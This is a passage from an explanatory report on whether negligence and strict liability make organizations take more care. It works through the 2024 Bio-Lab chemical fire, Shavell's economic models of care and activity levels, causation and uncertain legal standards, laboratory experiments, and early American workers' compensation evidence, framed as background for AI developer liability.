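# Does Negligence Liability Make Organizations Take More Care? The Evidence and What It Suggests for AI Developers

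## What are negligence, strict liability and fines, and how is their effect on care measured?

Tort law is the part of private law under which someone who causes harm can be required to compensate the person harmed. Under negligence, the rule for most of tort law, the injurer pays only if they took less care than the law required. Under strict liability, which applies to a smaller part, the injurer pays however careful they were. Many lawyers and economists think both rules also prevent accidents, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. This effect is called deterrence.

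Whether deterrence happens is a factual question, and it is hard to answer. AI developers have only a short record of responding to liability, so most of the evidence has to come from older industries.

### One chemical fire under four rules

On September 29, 2024, a fire broke out at a plant in Conyers, Georgia, where Bio-Lab makes swimming pool chemicals. Neighbors sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia summarized their allegations in *In re Bio-Lab Class Actions* (2025). The authorities told more than 17,000 people to evacuate and over 90,000 to shelter in place. Pittman Construction, a local firm, sent more than 125 employees home for three days and lost revenue. The court had to treat these allegations as true at this stage because it was deciding which claims could proceed, not who was to blame.

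Who ends up bearing losses like these depends on the rule in force.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nobody proves anything | Nobody |
| Negligence | The injured person: the company took too little care, and this caused the loss | The injured person |
| Strict liability | The injured person: the strict rule covers the activity, and the activity caused the loss | The injured person |
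| Government fine | The agency: the company broke a rule | The government |

With no liability, Pittman Construction and the neighbors would bear their own losses. Bio-Lab would have some reason to take care, since it would lose whatever burned, but little financial reason to protect anyone off its site.

A company is negligent if it takes less than due care, the level of precaution that a court requires. The legal economist Shavell (2002) explains in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that the court must determine how large the loss was, how much care the company took, and how much it should have taken. To decide how much care was due, the court needs some idea of what further precautions would have cost and how much they would have reduced the risk. *Lawsuit filed over injuries tied to Rockdale County BioLab chemical fire* (95.5 WSB, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, even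 a small amount of water can set off a runaway reaction in one of the chemicals stored at the Conyers warehouse, and that officials say the building's sprinkler system was corroding. A neighbor might argue that a reasonable operator would have replaced the system. If the neighbor can't prove that or some other lapse, they recover nothing, however ill the smoke made them.

Under strict liability, the parties argue about whether the activity is covered instead of about the pipes. Georgia courts apply strict liability only where a statute provides for it or where the activity is "abnormally dangerous," a label they have historically reserved for things like blasting and vicious animals. The usual test has six factors: how high the risk is, how bad the harm would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers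 outweigh its value to the community. Courts tend to give the most weight to whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. The neighbors' two claims were therefore in tension, because the negligence claim required showing that careful storage would have prevented the fire, while the strict liability claim required showing that no amount of care could make the storage safe. The court let them argue both and allowed the strict liability claim to proceed, though it called the question close.

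Money from a private suit goes to the people who were hurt, but slowly and in amounts that are hard to predict. After a 2004 fire at the same site, the Chemtura Corporation agreed to put $7 million into a fund for residents, property owners and businesses, according to Pool & Spa News' *Settlement Reached Over 2004 BioLab Blaze*. By the time a court approved the deal, more than four years had passed and Chemtura had filed for bankruptcy. *Two new proposed class-action lawsuits seek damages over BioLab fire* (Kirkland, 2026) reports that plaintiffs were still filing suits over the 2024 fire two years later. *Georgia man’s $70M verdict may be slashed in landmark toxic gas case* (Manins, 2026) describes a Georgia appeals court ruling that upheld a $70 million verdict for one man against the owners of a sterilization plant, but left open a new trial that could cut it by two thirds.

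The fine for the 2024 fire was much smaller. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, concluded that improperly stored chemicals had caused the fire. It cited six violations and proposed $61,473 in penalties, which the company could contest, according to OSHA's *US Department of Labor cites Bio-Lab Inc. after chemical fire in Conyers*. That is about $3.60 for each person told to evacuate, and none of it goes to them. But unlike a neighbor who sues, an agency needs to show only that a rule was broken, so it can act before anyone gets hurt.

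### Who answers for the mistake, and who pays

If a warehouse worker had stacked the drums in the wrong place, the worker could not have paid for a closed highway and thousands of disrupted households. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. Shavell's economic rationale is that an employee's savings are usually tiny next to the damage a large operation can do, so the threat of a personal lawsuit gives the employee little reason to take care. The firm has far more to lose, and it can choose its staff, write the instructions and organize the site. The argument is weaker when the party in charge cannot judge the work, as when a homeowner hires a national pest-control company and is unable to supervise it. The Conyers neighbors also sued Bio-Lab's parent companies and an investment firm that they say controls them,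 which raises the separate question of how far up a chain of ownership liability reaches.

To deter an organization, a threat to its money must change what managers buy and enforce, and those changes must affect what workers do, for example in a warehouse.

Most organizations carry liability insurance, which can produce moral hazard, meaning that they take less care because someone else will bear the loss. The size of this effect varies with the insurance arrangement. In *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (1994), the law professor Gary Schwartz found that most doctors at the time held policies priced without regard to their own record of claims. Ford, the City of Los Angeles and many hospitals had no liability insurance and paid out of their own funds. Many manufacturers were in between, with policies that had deductibles and experience rating, under which the premium depends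 on the policyholder's own claims. The share of a verdict that a defendant bore could therefore range from almost nothing to the full amount.

### How researchers look for an effect

*The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives* (Dewees and Trebilcock, 1992) distinguishes two ways of judging whether liability deters. The first is to check the inputs: whether victims can get to court, whether companies know what the law requires of them, and whether damages match the harm. If these conditions aren't met, deterrence is unlikely. The second is to check the outputs, which are changes in behavior and in the number of people hurt. Output studies test deterrence more directly and make up most of the statistical literature.

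The simplest design is a before-and-after comparison. Imagine that a state moves its chemical plants from negligence to strict liability, and serious leaks fall from 50 a year to 40. Ten fewer leaks looks like success, but leaks may have been falling anyway as equipment improved. A difference-in-differences study adds a comparison state that kept its old law. If leaks there fell from 48 to 43 over the same years, the estimated effect of the law is

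(40 − 50) − (43 − 48) = −5.

Half of the new law's apparent effect was due to a general trend. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two states would have followed parallel trends without the law.

That assumption often fails because legislatures tend to change the law in response to the harm that the researcher wants to study, a problem called policy endogeneity. If a state adopts strict liability after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better even without the law, so the law will look more effective than it is. If leaks were instead rising for a lasting reason, such as aging plants, a law that prevents some of them can appear to have no effect.

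A change in liability also changes the incentive to report accidents, as well as the incentive to prevent them. Workers who gain a right to compensation have a new reason to report a sore back, and a manager who fears a lawsuit has a reason to leave a small leak out of the log. Recorded injuries then rise and recorded leaks fall, though the actual danger may not have changed. Researchers therefore like to count deaths, which are hard to hide, but deaths are also rare and so provide less data.

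The last problem is that many reforms have effects too small to detect, partly because the accidents are rare. If a state averages 40 serious leaks a year and they occur independently, the yearly count will usually vary between roughly 28 and 52 by chance alone. A reform that prevented two leaks a year would be undetectable within that variation. Detecting even the five prevented leaks in the example above would require data from many years or many states.

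No-fault car insurance provides a real case. Injured people claim from an insurer without having to show who was to blame, and drivers are partly or fully protected from lawsuits. If liability makes people drive carefully, no-fault should lead to more crashes. Dewees and Trebilcock found the American evidence "hopelessly ambiguous" and noted that almost all the American schemes had kept much of fault liability. Quebec entirely abolished the right to sue over road injuries in 1978. One study found that road deaths then rose by 7 percent, or about 100 a year, and another put the rise closer to 150.

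Quebec's large reform produced a clearer result, but its cause is disputed. Quebec also introduced flat premiums, which made driving cheaper for high-risk groups such as young men, and enforced compulsory insurance more strictly. Both researchers found that deaths rose. The one who estimated 7 percent attributed the rise mostly to these two changes, while the other attributed a substantial part of it to drivers taking less care once they were no longer liable.

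### How much deterrence is enough to count

Researchers disagree about whether tort law deters partly because they are testing different claims. Schwartz distinguished a strong claim from a moderate one. The strong claim is that liability deters as thoroughly as economic models predict, and so produces the ideal amount of care. The moderate claim is that liability adds a meaningful amount of care, but much less than the models predict.

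Skeptics of the time argued that conscience, reputation, fear for one's own safety and government regulation might already produce whatever care people are going to take, leaving liability with nothing to add. They also argued that liability might be futile because insurers pay, because many accidents are moments of inattention, or because people do not know the law. Schwartz thought that each point was strong in some settings and weak in others. Fear for one's own safety gives a pilot good reason to avoid a crash, but it has little effect on a manufacturer that is not present when its product fails. Ordinary people may misjudge a small chance of a lawsuit, but large institutions ought to be reasonably good at estimating what they might owe.

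He concluded that the strong claim is wrong and the moderate one generally holds. He also found that both sides went beyond their evidence. Critics showed that deterrence was imperfect but wrote as if it were absent, while economists cited studies showing some deterrence and then built theories that needed it to be complete. His conclusion about the moderate claim is more a judgment than a measurement, because he relied on interviews and reports as well as statistics.

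The rest of this report tests the moderate claim. Liability can be worth having without being perfect, and hospitals or factories that fall short of ideal care might still do worse without it.

### What the reviews of the evidence found

*Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021), the broadest recent assessment, reviews earlier surveys of research on medical malpractice, road accidents, the liability of company directors to their shareholders, defective products, environmental damage and workplace injuries. In all but one of these areas, it found no conclusive evidence that liability deters or that it does not, and its summary was "we do not know." The exception was directors' liability, where executives took more risks when insurance shielded them.

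That verdict deserves respect, but the evidence behind it is very uneven. For malpractice, they drew on a systematic review of 37 studies published as late as 2019. For products, the environment and workplaces, they relied only on the 1992 review by Dewees and Trebilcock, in which they counted two studies on products, four on the environment and five on workplaces. So in the areas most like industrial risk, the "inconclusive" verdict is based on eleven studies that are now more than thirty years old, some of them historical sketches with no statistical test.

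Dewees and Trebilcock called their judgment of tort law as a deterrent "relatively bleak." Deterrence looked strongest for road accidents and weakest for environmental harm, where causes are uncertain and victims scattered. In workplaces, they thought the charges employers pay for workers' compensation, which covers injuries regardless of fault, deterred more than lawsuits had. They expected more from regulation than from tort law in most areas, but noted that governments had sometimes adopted the regulations because of the threat of lawsuits. Where that happened, attributing the effect to regulation understates the effect of liability.

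Another limit, which van Rooij and Brownlee stress, is that most of the studies look at what happened when liability was reduced, through caps on damages or no-fault schemes, and few look at what happened when it was increased. An increase need not have the opposite effect of a reduction. A hospital that has bought monitors and trained its nurses to use them is unlikely to get rid of them because a legislature has capped damages. Care that liability brought about may continue after liability is reduced, so a study of a cap could find no effect even though liability had increased care. New liability, for AI developers or anyone else, would be an increase, and there is less evidence on the effects of increases.

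"Inconclusive" is also easy to misread as "no effect." Suppose researchers estimate that a law cut leaks by 5 percent, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. The true effect could be anything from a 17 percent cut to a 7 percent rise. Researchers usually call this "no significant effect," but the study was too imprecise to show whether the law had an effect. By contrast, an estimate of zero with a margin of one point would be real evidence against deterrence.

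The road studies are inconclusive, but they lean towards the moderate claim. Of those that van Rooij and Brownlee tally, six found more fatal accidents under no-fault, with increases between 2 and 15 percent, and five found no effect. One of the reviews they draw on concluded that the idea of no-fault reducing fatalities had been all but put to rest. If no-fault made no difference, chance errors should have led a few studies to find fewer deaths. This imbalance is weak evidence, however, because several of the studies cover the same American reforms and journals may prefer striking results.

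## Why would liability produce more care, and when does negligence differ from strict liability?

Economists treat care as something a company buys. A better sprinkler system costs money and makes a fire less likely, and the company will pay for it if it expects to save more than it spends. Liability can make the company pay for its neighbors' losses too, so preventing a fire can save it more.

### The basic model

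Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A company spends x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The expected harm, meaning the average over many years, is p(x)h. The best level of care is the one that minimizes the total

x + p(x)h.

This total counts a dollar of the company's spending and a dollar of the victims' losses equally.

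Suppose a fire at a chemical plant would cause $100 million of harm to the neighbors, and the owner can choose among three levels of care.

| Level of care | Yearly cost of care | Yearly risk of a fire | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Basic | $0.5m | 1.5% | $1.5m | $2.0m |
| Extra | $1.5m | 1% | $1.0m | $2.5m |

Basic care is best. It costs $0.5 million and prevents $1.5 million of expected harm. Extra care would be safer, but it would cost another $1 million and prevent only another $0.5 million of expected harm. A plant that takes basic care will still have a fire about once every 67 years.

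With no liability, the owner has no reason to spend anything on the neighbors' safety. Under strict liability, the owner pays for both the care and the fire damage, so its costs are the totals in the last column, and it chooses basic care because that total is the lowest.

Suppose a court applying negligence sets due care at the basic level. An owner who takes no care then expects to pay $3.0 million a year in damages. An owner who takes basic care pays only the $0.5 million it costs, because the owner isn't liable for the fires that happen anyway. Extra care costs $1.5 million and gives no further protection from lawsuits, so the owner again chooses basic care. The economist John Prather Brown proved in 1973 that this result is general. If courts set due care at the best level, both rules lead companies to take it.

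The result assumes that the owner knows the risks and cares only about its average costs, that victims always sue, that the owner can pay, and that the court makes no mistakes. It also assumes that victims can't protect themselves. If they can, pure strict liability gives them no financial reason to do so, since they expect full compensation. Courts deal with this problem by reducing or denying payment to careless victims. The problem matters a great deal when the victims are pedestrians, but much less when they are people who live near a chemical plant.

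### How much of the activity takes place

Even if all these assumptions hold, the choice of rule can determine whether the plant stays open. Suppose the plant earns its owner $1.2 million a year before the costs of care and accidents. Under negligence, the owner spends $0.5 million on basic care, keeps $0.7 million and stays open. Under strict liability, the owner would also pay $1.5 million a year in expected damages and lose $0.8 million a year, so it closes the plant. Closing is the better outcome because the plant produces $1.2 million of value at a total cost of $2.0 million.

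*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) introduced this distinction between the level of care and the level of activity. Under negligence, a driver who always drives carefully owes nothing to the pedestrians he hits, so he has no reason to count their injuries when deciding whether to go for a drive, and he will sometimes go "on a mere whim." Similarly, if careful taxi companies don't pay for the accidents that still happen, fares will be too low and people will take too many taxis.

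In the example, any plant that earns between $0.5 million and $2.0 million a year will operate under negligence and close under strict liability. The $1.5 million difference is the expected harm that remains after the owner has taken due care. The choice between the rules therefore matters most for activities that are dangerous even when done carefully.

The argument assumes that the owner's earnings equal the plant's full value. If the plant also produced $1 million a year of benefits that the owner couldn't charge for, such as training workers whom other firms later hire, it would be worth $2.2 million a year. Strict liability would then close the plant even though it was worth keeping open.

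The difference between the rules is smaller when the victims are customers who know the risk. Under negligence, diners bear the risk of food poisoning that remains after a restaurant has taken due care. If they know how large that risk is, they will treat it as part of the price of a meal and eat out the right amount, but if they underestimate it, they will eat out too often. Under strict liability, the restaurant adds the cost of compensation to the bill, so diners don't need to know the risk. People who live near a chemical plant aren't its customers, so they can't respond to the risk by buying less from it.

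### What courts have to know

Under strict liability, a court needs to measure only the harm. To judge negligence at the chemical plant, it would also need to know which precautions the owner took and the costs and risks in the table above, even for precautions the owner never took.

Negligence therefore works poorly for precautions that courts can't observe or evaluate, such as how often a driver checked the mirror. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep the crane because it knows a victim would struggle to prove that a newer one was clearly necessary. Under strict liability, the firm would pay for any crane accident, so it has a reason to replace the crane if that is worth the money. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, a later article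 with the same title as the 2005 survey, says courts would also find it hard to include research and development in a standard of care.

The simple model also falsely implies that nobody is ever negligent, because taking due care is cheaper for everyone. Shavell gives several reasons why courts find negligence anyway. Courts make mistakes, people don't know what the law requires, some injurers have too little money to worry about damages, and firms can't fully control their employees. The last reason is especially important for organizations. A company may choose the right safety policy and still employ someone who leaves a valve open. Under vicarious liability, the company pays for that employee's negligence even if it supervised him well, so for such lapses a negligence rule affects it much as strict liability would.

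### Should strict liability cover common activities?

Strict liability thus has two advantages in the model: it affects how much people engage in an activity, and it encourages precautions that courts can't see. Shavell uses both to argue that American courts apply strict liability too narrowly. Those courts generally require that an activity be uncommon and that it be very dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Shavell accepts the danger requirement but would abolish the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

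Courts interpret "common" broadly, and have at times included operating dams, storing petroleum products and transporting hazardous substances. Even an activity that only one company carries out can count as common if it is present throughout a community, as a gas company's pipelines are. Shavell imagines one person in a town doing something so dangerous that strict liability would usefully reduce the risk. If many people start doing the same thing, the reason for strict liability applies to each of them, and the total harm is larger. But because the activity is now common, the law exempts them all from strict liability.

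He reports that no other country appears to have this restriction. He traces it to the 1938 *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, and argues that the summary's advisers devised the rule themselves instead of finding it in earlier cases.

Defenders of the restriction argue that broader strict liability would discourage useful activities, that people already guard against familiar dangers, and that strict liability suits only risks that one party imposes on another, not risks that people impose on each other. Shavell rejects all three. In the model he is right about the first, since a business that closes because it can't pay for the harm it does ought to close. That argument is stronger where a business provides large benefits that don't show up in its earnings, or where courts award damages greater than the harm. The argument about mutual risks has some force for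 drivers who collide with each other, and Shavell doesn't propose strict liability for those collisions. It has little force for a chemical plant, because its neighbors pose no comparable danger to it.

### When a careless company might not have to pay

So far we have assumed that every victim sues and wins. In practice, victims may not know who harmed them, for example when pollution has several possible sources, or they may find a lawsuit too expensive. Let q be the chance that an owner who is legally liable for a fire actually has to pay.

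Under strict liability, the owner's expected cost in millions of dollars is 3.0q with no care and 0.5 + 1.5q with basic care. Basic care is cheaper only if 1.5q is more than 0.5, so q must exceed 1/3. Under negligence, the expected cost is 3.0q with no care and 0.5 with basic care, so q needs to exceed only 1/6. Basic care is cheaper at a lower chance of payment under negligence because it removes all of the owner's liability, but only half under strict liability.

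If the victims of only one fire in four are paid, for example, a strictly liable owner would expect to pay $0.75 million with no care and $0.875 million with basic care, so the owner would take no care. Under negligence, the same owner would expect to pay $0.75 million with no care and $0.5 million with basic care, and would take basic care. This is the main theoretical reason to prefer negligence when lawsuits are unreliable.

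### Accidents that due care would not have prevented

The legal scholars Mark Grady (1983) and Marcel Kahan (1989) pointed out that this advantage depends on the mistaken assumption that a negligent owner pays for every fire. Courts usually make a negligent party pay only for harm that due care would have prevented.

Kahan's example is a cricket field that should have a fence 10 feet high. If the owner builds it one inch too low, he is liable for balls that pass through that inch, but not for balls that fly over at 12 feet, since a proper fence wouldn't have stopped them either. Visscher (2011), in *Wrongfulness as a Necessary Cause of the Losses*, concludes that courts in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany follow this approach, and cites American cases that do the same. In one, from 1918, the defendant had negligently let the overflow outlets of its reservoirs clog. The negligence had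 not caused the flood that followed, because the storm was so severe that even clear outlets couldn't have carried the water away.

At the chemical plant, basic care would prevent only half of the fires that happen with no care. A careless owner who pays only for those fires has an expected liability of

q × (3% − 1.5%) × $100m = $1.5m × q.

Basic care is then worth its $0.5 million only if q exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as under strict liability, so negligence no longer has an advantage. Visscher shows that the same reasoning applies when courts award less than the full harm and when companies have too few assets to pay, a problem covered in a later section.

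How far this correction applies depends on the evidence. Anyone can see how high a ball flew, but after a fire it may be impossible to tell whether a better sprinkler system would have stopped it. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Forseeability*, explains that courts traditionally award full damages if the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and nothing otherwise. If the neighbors' only evidence is the risks in the table, the chance that carelessness caused the fire is exactly 50 percent, so they narrowly lose. If basic care cut the risk to 1.4 percent instead of 1.5, the chance would be 53 percent. The neighbors could then win after every fire, and negligence would regain its advantage. If basic care cut the risk only to 1.6 percent, they would lose every time, and the owner would have no reason to take care.

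Courts can avoid this cliff by making the defendant pay a share of each loss equal to the chance that it was responsible. The careless owner would then pay $50 million after every fire, and its expected liability would again be $1.5 million. American courts have sometimes used a version of this approach. In a 1980 case about the drug DES, victims couldn't show whose pills had harmed them, so the court made each manufacturer pay in proportion to its market share.

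*Causation and Care in Tort Law* (Hylton 2015) also has mixed findings. Once the analysis includes causation, negligence can produce too much care or too little, depending on how likely other causes are to intervene. The claim that negligence works better than strict liability when lawsuits are unreliable is therefore true only where courts hold careless companies liable for accidents that would have happened anyway.

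### Raising damages to make up for the cases that are missed

The usual remedy when a liable company is unlikely to pay is to raise damages. If the company pays with probability q, damages of h/q make its expected payment equal to the harm, h. If q is 1/4, a court would award $400 million for a $100 million fire. The owner's expected costs under strict liability would return to $3.0 million, $2.0 million and $2.5 million, and it would choose basic care.

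This works only if the company has $400 million and someone can estimate q. If courts multiply damages when they don't need to, they can lead companies to take too much care. Suppose victims always sue and courts triple the damages. Under strict liability, basic care costs the owner $5.0 million and extra care costs $4.5 million, so the owner takes extra care even though it costs more than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, tripling the damages doesn't have this effect as long as the standard is clear, because the owner can still avoid all liability by taking basic care.

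### When the company doesn't know what the court will require

The legal standard is often unclear, because "reasonable care" is vague and a company has to choose its precautions before a court interprets the phrase. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty has two opposing effects. A careless company might avoid liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But each additional precaution also improves its chance of winning in court, which can make it worth taking more care than is best.

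Either effect can be larger. Suppose an owner found negligent pays for every fire, and consider two courts. The demanding court would always find the owner negligent if the owner took no care, would do so with an 80 percent chance if the owner took basic care, and would never do so if the owner took extra care. The erratic court barely distinguishes between these levels of care, so the chances are 25, 20 and 15 percent.

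| Court | Cost with no care | Cost with basic care | Cost with extra care | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | $3.0m | $1.7m | $1.5m | Extra care |
| Erratic | $0.75m | $0.80m | $1.65m | No care |

An owner's incentive to be more careful depends on how much care improves its chances in court. Extra care turns a probable loss into a certain win before the demanding court. It makes little difference to the erratic court's verdict, so an owner facing that court saves its money and risks losing.

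Uncertainty also changes the right multiplier for damages. Before the erratic court, raising damages from $100 million to $120 million would be enough to make basic care the owner's cheapest choice. The usual formula would multiply them by five, because an owner with basic care loses one case in five. Before the demanding court, damages should go down. At $70 million, the owner would switch from extra care to basic care. Calfee and Craswell derived this result in general form and found that the best multiplier can be less than one. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) later showed that dividing the harm by the probability of punishment gives the wrong penalty under several common ways of setting damages.

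Under the limit that Grady and Kahan described, a negligent owner pays only for the additional harm that its carelessness caused, so falling just short of the standard costs it little. Before the demanding court, basic care would then cost the owner $0.9 million instead of $1.7 million, and it would no longer have any reason to take extra care. Calfee and Craswell proved that under this limit an uncertain standard can lead to too little care but never to too much.

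### When the company and its neighbors disagree about the risk

The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but there may be too little data about a new technology for that. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, mentions an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive billions of miles to demonstrate their safety, which could take hundreds of years.

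Franzoni shows that the two rules then depend on different people's beliefs. Under strict liability, the company weighs the costs and risks itself, so its care depends on its own view of the danger. Under negligence, the court sets the standard of care. He argues that the court should use the victims' view of the danger, because they bear the risk that remains once the company has met the standard.

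Suppose the neighbors accept the risk estimates in the first table, while the owner thinks each risk is only a fifth as large. Under strict liability, the owner expects to pay $0.6 million with no care and $0.8 million with basic care, so it takes no care. Under negligence with liability for every fire, it expects to pay $0.6 million with no care and $0.5 million with basic care, so it takes basic care. An owner that thinks the risk is a fifth of its true size behaves like one that has a one-in-five chance of having to pay. As before, negligence loses its advantage if the owner pays only for the fires that basic care would have prevented.

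Franzoni recommends strict liability with damages above the harm when the company is less worried than the victims, even though negligence might seem the better rule for overconfident companies. He recommends negligence when the company is more worried. He reasons that worried victims highly value a promise of compensation, while a confident company thinks the promise will cost it little, so both would agree to it. In the example, damages would have to exceed about $167 million before the owner thought basic care was worth paying for.

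He judges the rules by what the parties would agree to, given their beliefs, which isn't the same as preventing the most accidents. If the goal is deterrence, his proposal needs the higher damages. If a legislature adopted strict liability and left damages at $100 million, this owner would take no care. There would then be twice as many fires as with basic care, if the neighbors were right.

### Two laboratory tests

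Researchers can rarely observe how much care a real company takes, but they can observe how much care people take in a laboratory experiment. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013), a working paper from the University of Franche-Comté, tested the model on students in Jena, Germany. The students earned their starting money by doing sums, and 180 went on to the main experiment, 60 under each of three rules.

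Each student played a company with 40 tokens. In every round, there was a 5 percent chance of an accident that would wipe out another participant's money, either 30 or 50 tokens. The student could pay one token to cut the chance to 1 percent. With no liability, the student lost nothing if an accident happened. Under strict liability, the student had to compensate the victim as far as the tokens allowed. Under negligence, the student had to do so only if they hadn't paid for safety that round.

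People who cared only about their own money would never have paid for safety without liability, but would always have paid for it under either liability rule.

| Rule | Average share of rounds in which students paid for safety | Students who almost never paid | Students who almost always paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Strict liability | 66% | 8% | 37% |
| Negligence | 70% | 10% | 43% |

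Both liability rules increased care by more than chance would explain, and the small difference between their effects could easily be chance. So the model was right about the direction of the effect and about the two rules being equivalent, but it predicted an increase of 100 percentage points, and the actual increases were only 16 and 20.

Without liability, students already took half of the possible care, and those who rated themselves as more selfish paid for safety less often. Under the liability rules, this link between selfishness and care disappeared. Liability seems to have worked mostly by changing the behavior of people who would otherwise have taken little care, which fits the moderate claim about deterrence better than the strong one. The results also partly support the skeptics who think that conscience accounts for much of the care people take.

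The tiny stakes make it less surprising that students did not always pay for safety under liability. When the victim had 30 tokens, paying for safety under strict liability cost the student one token and saved 1.2 on average, a gain worth about three euro cents. Real companies face much larger sums, but their managers are also spending other people's money and may never see the victims.

The experiment also left out most of the conditions under which the two rules should differ. The students knew exactly what due care was, and they always had to pay if they were liable. A careless student under negligence paid for every accident, including those that care wouldn't have prevented. The students also couldn't choose how much of the activity to do, so the experiment couldn't test the prediction about activity levels. In an earlier experiment, published by Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter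 in 1990, the two rules did produce different behavior. People complied steadily with a negligence standard over 35 rounds, but under strict liability they took too much care at first and too little later.

*Assuring Civil Damages Adequately Deter* (Eisenberg and Engel, 2014) used a public good game to study the size and certainty of damages. In such games, each player can keep their money or put it into a common pot that benefits everyone. Keeping it is better for the individual but worse for the group, and contributions usually fall as the game goes on. In this experiment, players could claim damages from those who contributed too little. The damages equaled the harm to a single player in the first version, the harm to the whole group (as in a class action) in the second, and three times the harm in the third. In the first two versions, Eisenberg and Engel also varied the chance that a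 player would be entitled to claim.

Damages for one player's harm slowed the decline in cooperation but didn't stop it. Eisenberg and Engel found that class-action damages kept cooperation stable if the chance of having to pay was high enough, and that treble damages could also keep it stable.

For example, suppose there are four players, and each dollar in the pot pays every player 40 cents. A player who keeps a dollar gains 60 cents and costs each of the other three 40 cents. If he has to compensate only one of them, he still gains 20 cents. If he can be made to compensate all three, or to pay one of them triple, he would owe $1.20, and keeping the dollar loses him money on average only if the chance of having to pay is more than one half. A company that harms thousands of people and expects a few of them to sue is in the same position as the player who compensates one person out of three.

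## Did workplaces become safer when employers' liability changed from negligence to strict liability?

Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three American states replaced negligence with workers' compensation, a form of strict liability under which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault. Because the states made the change in different years, researchers can compare them. Deaths probably fell in factories but seem to have risen in coal mines.

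### What an injured worker could claim

Under negligence liability, an employer had to hire competent workers, provide safe premises and equipment, enforce sensible rules and warn of dangers. Even if an injured worker proved negligence, the employer could escape liability with any of three defenses, which Fishback and Kantor (2000) describe in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*.

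Under "assumption of risk," a worker could not recover damages for dangers he had accepted by taking the job, so a steeplejack who tripped and fell off a steeple would probably get nothing. Under the "fellow servant" rule, the employer didn't pay if another employee had caused the accident, for example by propping a mine roof badly. This was an exception to vicarious liability, which allowed a passerby hurt by a careless employee to sue the company. Under "contributory negligence," workers lost their claim if their own carelessness had contributed to the accident, as when a motorman took a turn too fast and hit a wall.

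Few cases reached a verdict. The witnesses usually worked for the employer, and a final decision could take four years. In Minnesota, families and employers settled 89 percent of fatal accident cases out of court. Fishback and Kantor pooled several investigations from the period and found that about 43 percent of the families of men killed at work received nothing. The average payment, including the families who received nothing, was 56 percent of one year's earnings.

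Some states responded with employers' liability laws, which limited or abolished some of the defenses but still required workers to prove negligence. These laws are useful to researchers because they increased negligence liability without replacing it.

Workers' compensation went further by making fault irrelevant. According to Fishback's overview of its history, injured workers typically received medical treatment and up to two-thirds of their lost wages, and generally gave up the right to sue in return. New Jersey's 1911 law gave a widow with two children 45 percent of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks. If he had earned the average wage of $14.83 a week, these payments were worth $1,840 when he died. Under negligence, a payment of 56 percent of a year's earnings would have been about $415.

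The reform therefore changed both the liability rule and the amount paid for injuries. In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000), a later chapter of the same book, Fishback and Kantor estimate that workers' compensation was 1.7 to 4 times as generous as negligence when all injuries are counted. If deaths then fell, the cause could be the removal of the fault requirement or the larger payments.

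The payments were still small next to an employer's other costs. An insurer in New Jersey could expect to pay about $8.81 a year per worker, or 1.2 percent of earnings. A factory with 1,000 workers that prevented a tenth of its injuries would have saved about $880 a year, not much more than one worker's wages. It would have saved that money only if its insurer lowered its premium to match. Insurers at the time adjusted premiums more accurately for whole industries than for single firms.

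There is also a theoretical reason to expect no effect. Workers have a contract with the company that endangers them, so they resemble the restaurant's diners more than the chemical plant's neighbors. Chelius explains in *The Control of Industrial Accidents* that if workers knew the risks and bargaining cost nothing, they would demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. The employer would then pay for accidents whether or not it was liable. Liability would lower wages and raise compensation, but the number of accidents would stay the same. Wages did fall for nonunion coal and lumber workers after the reform, though unions largely prevented this in the building trades.

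### Fewer deaths in factories, more in coal mines

Chelius tested the prediction in a separate study, published in 1976, using death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940. He counted deaths from machinery, excluding motor vehicles, because this was the only consistent series that reflected industrial danger. About 87 percent of these deaths happened in workplaces. He compared each state's death rate with the national rate and accounted for state safety regulation. Machinery deaths declined under both employers' liability laws and workers' compensation.

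His measure has a serious weakness because he divided deaths by the size of the labor force, which is a poor guide to how many hours people spent near dangerous machines. If a state's farm workers moved into factories, its death rate could rise even though every factory had become safer. Dividing by the national rate does not remove this problem, because states industrialized at different paces.

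In 1992 another researcher, Buffum, reanalyzed the same deaths with more information about each state, including how much of its workforce was in mining or railroads and how many people worked for large firms. When he used Chelius's method, he found the same reduction. With other reasonable methods, workers' compensation still appeared to reduce deaths, but by less, and the effect was small enough that it could have been due to chance. So there is some evidence that factories became safer, but it isn't strong.

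Buffum also found that a 1906 federal law reduced railroad accidents. The law limited the fellow servant and contributory negligence defenses for interstate railroads, but workers still had to prove negligence, so this is evidence that a stronger negligence rule can increase safety.

In coal mining, by contrast, Fishback found that death rates were 20 percent higher under employers' liability laws and 28 percent higher under workers' compensation. The study covered the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and took account of mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and the number of days the mines were open. The 20 percent increase meant one more death a year for every 965 miners. By the same arithmetic, the 28 percent increase meant one more for about every 690.

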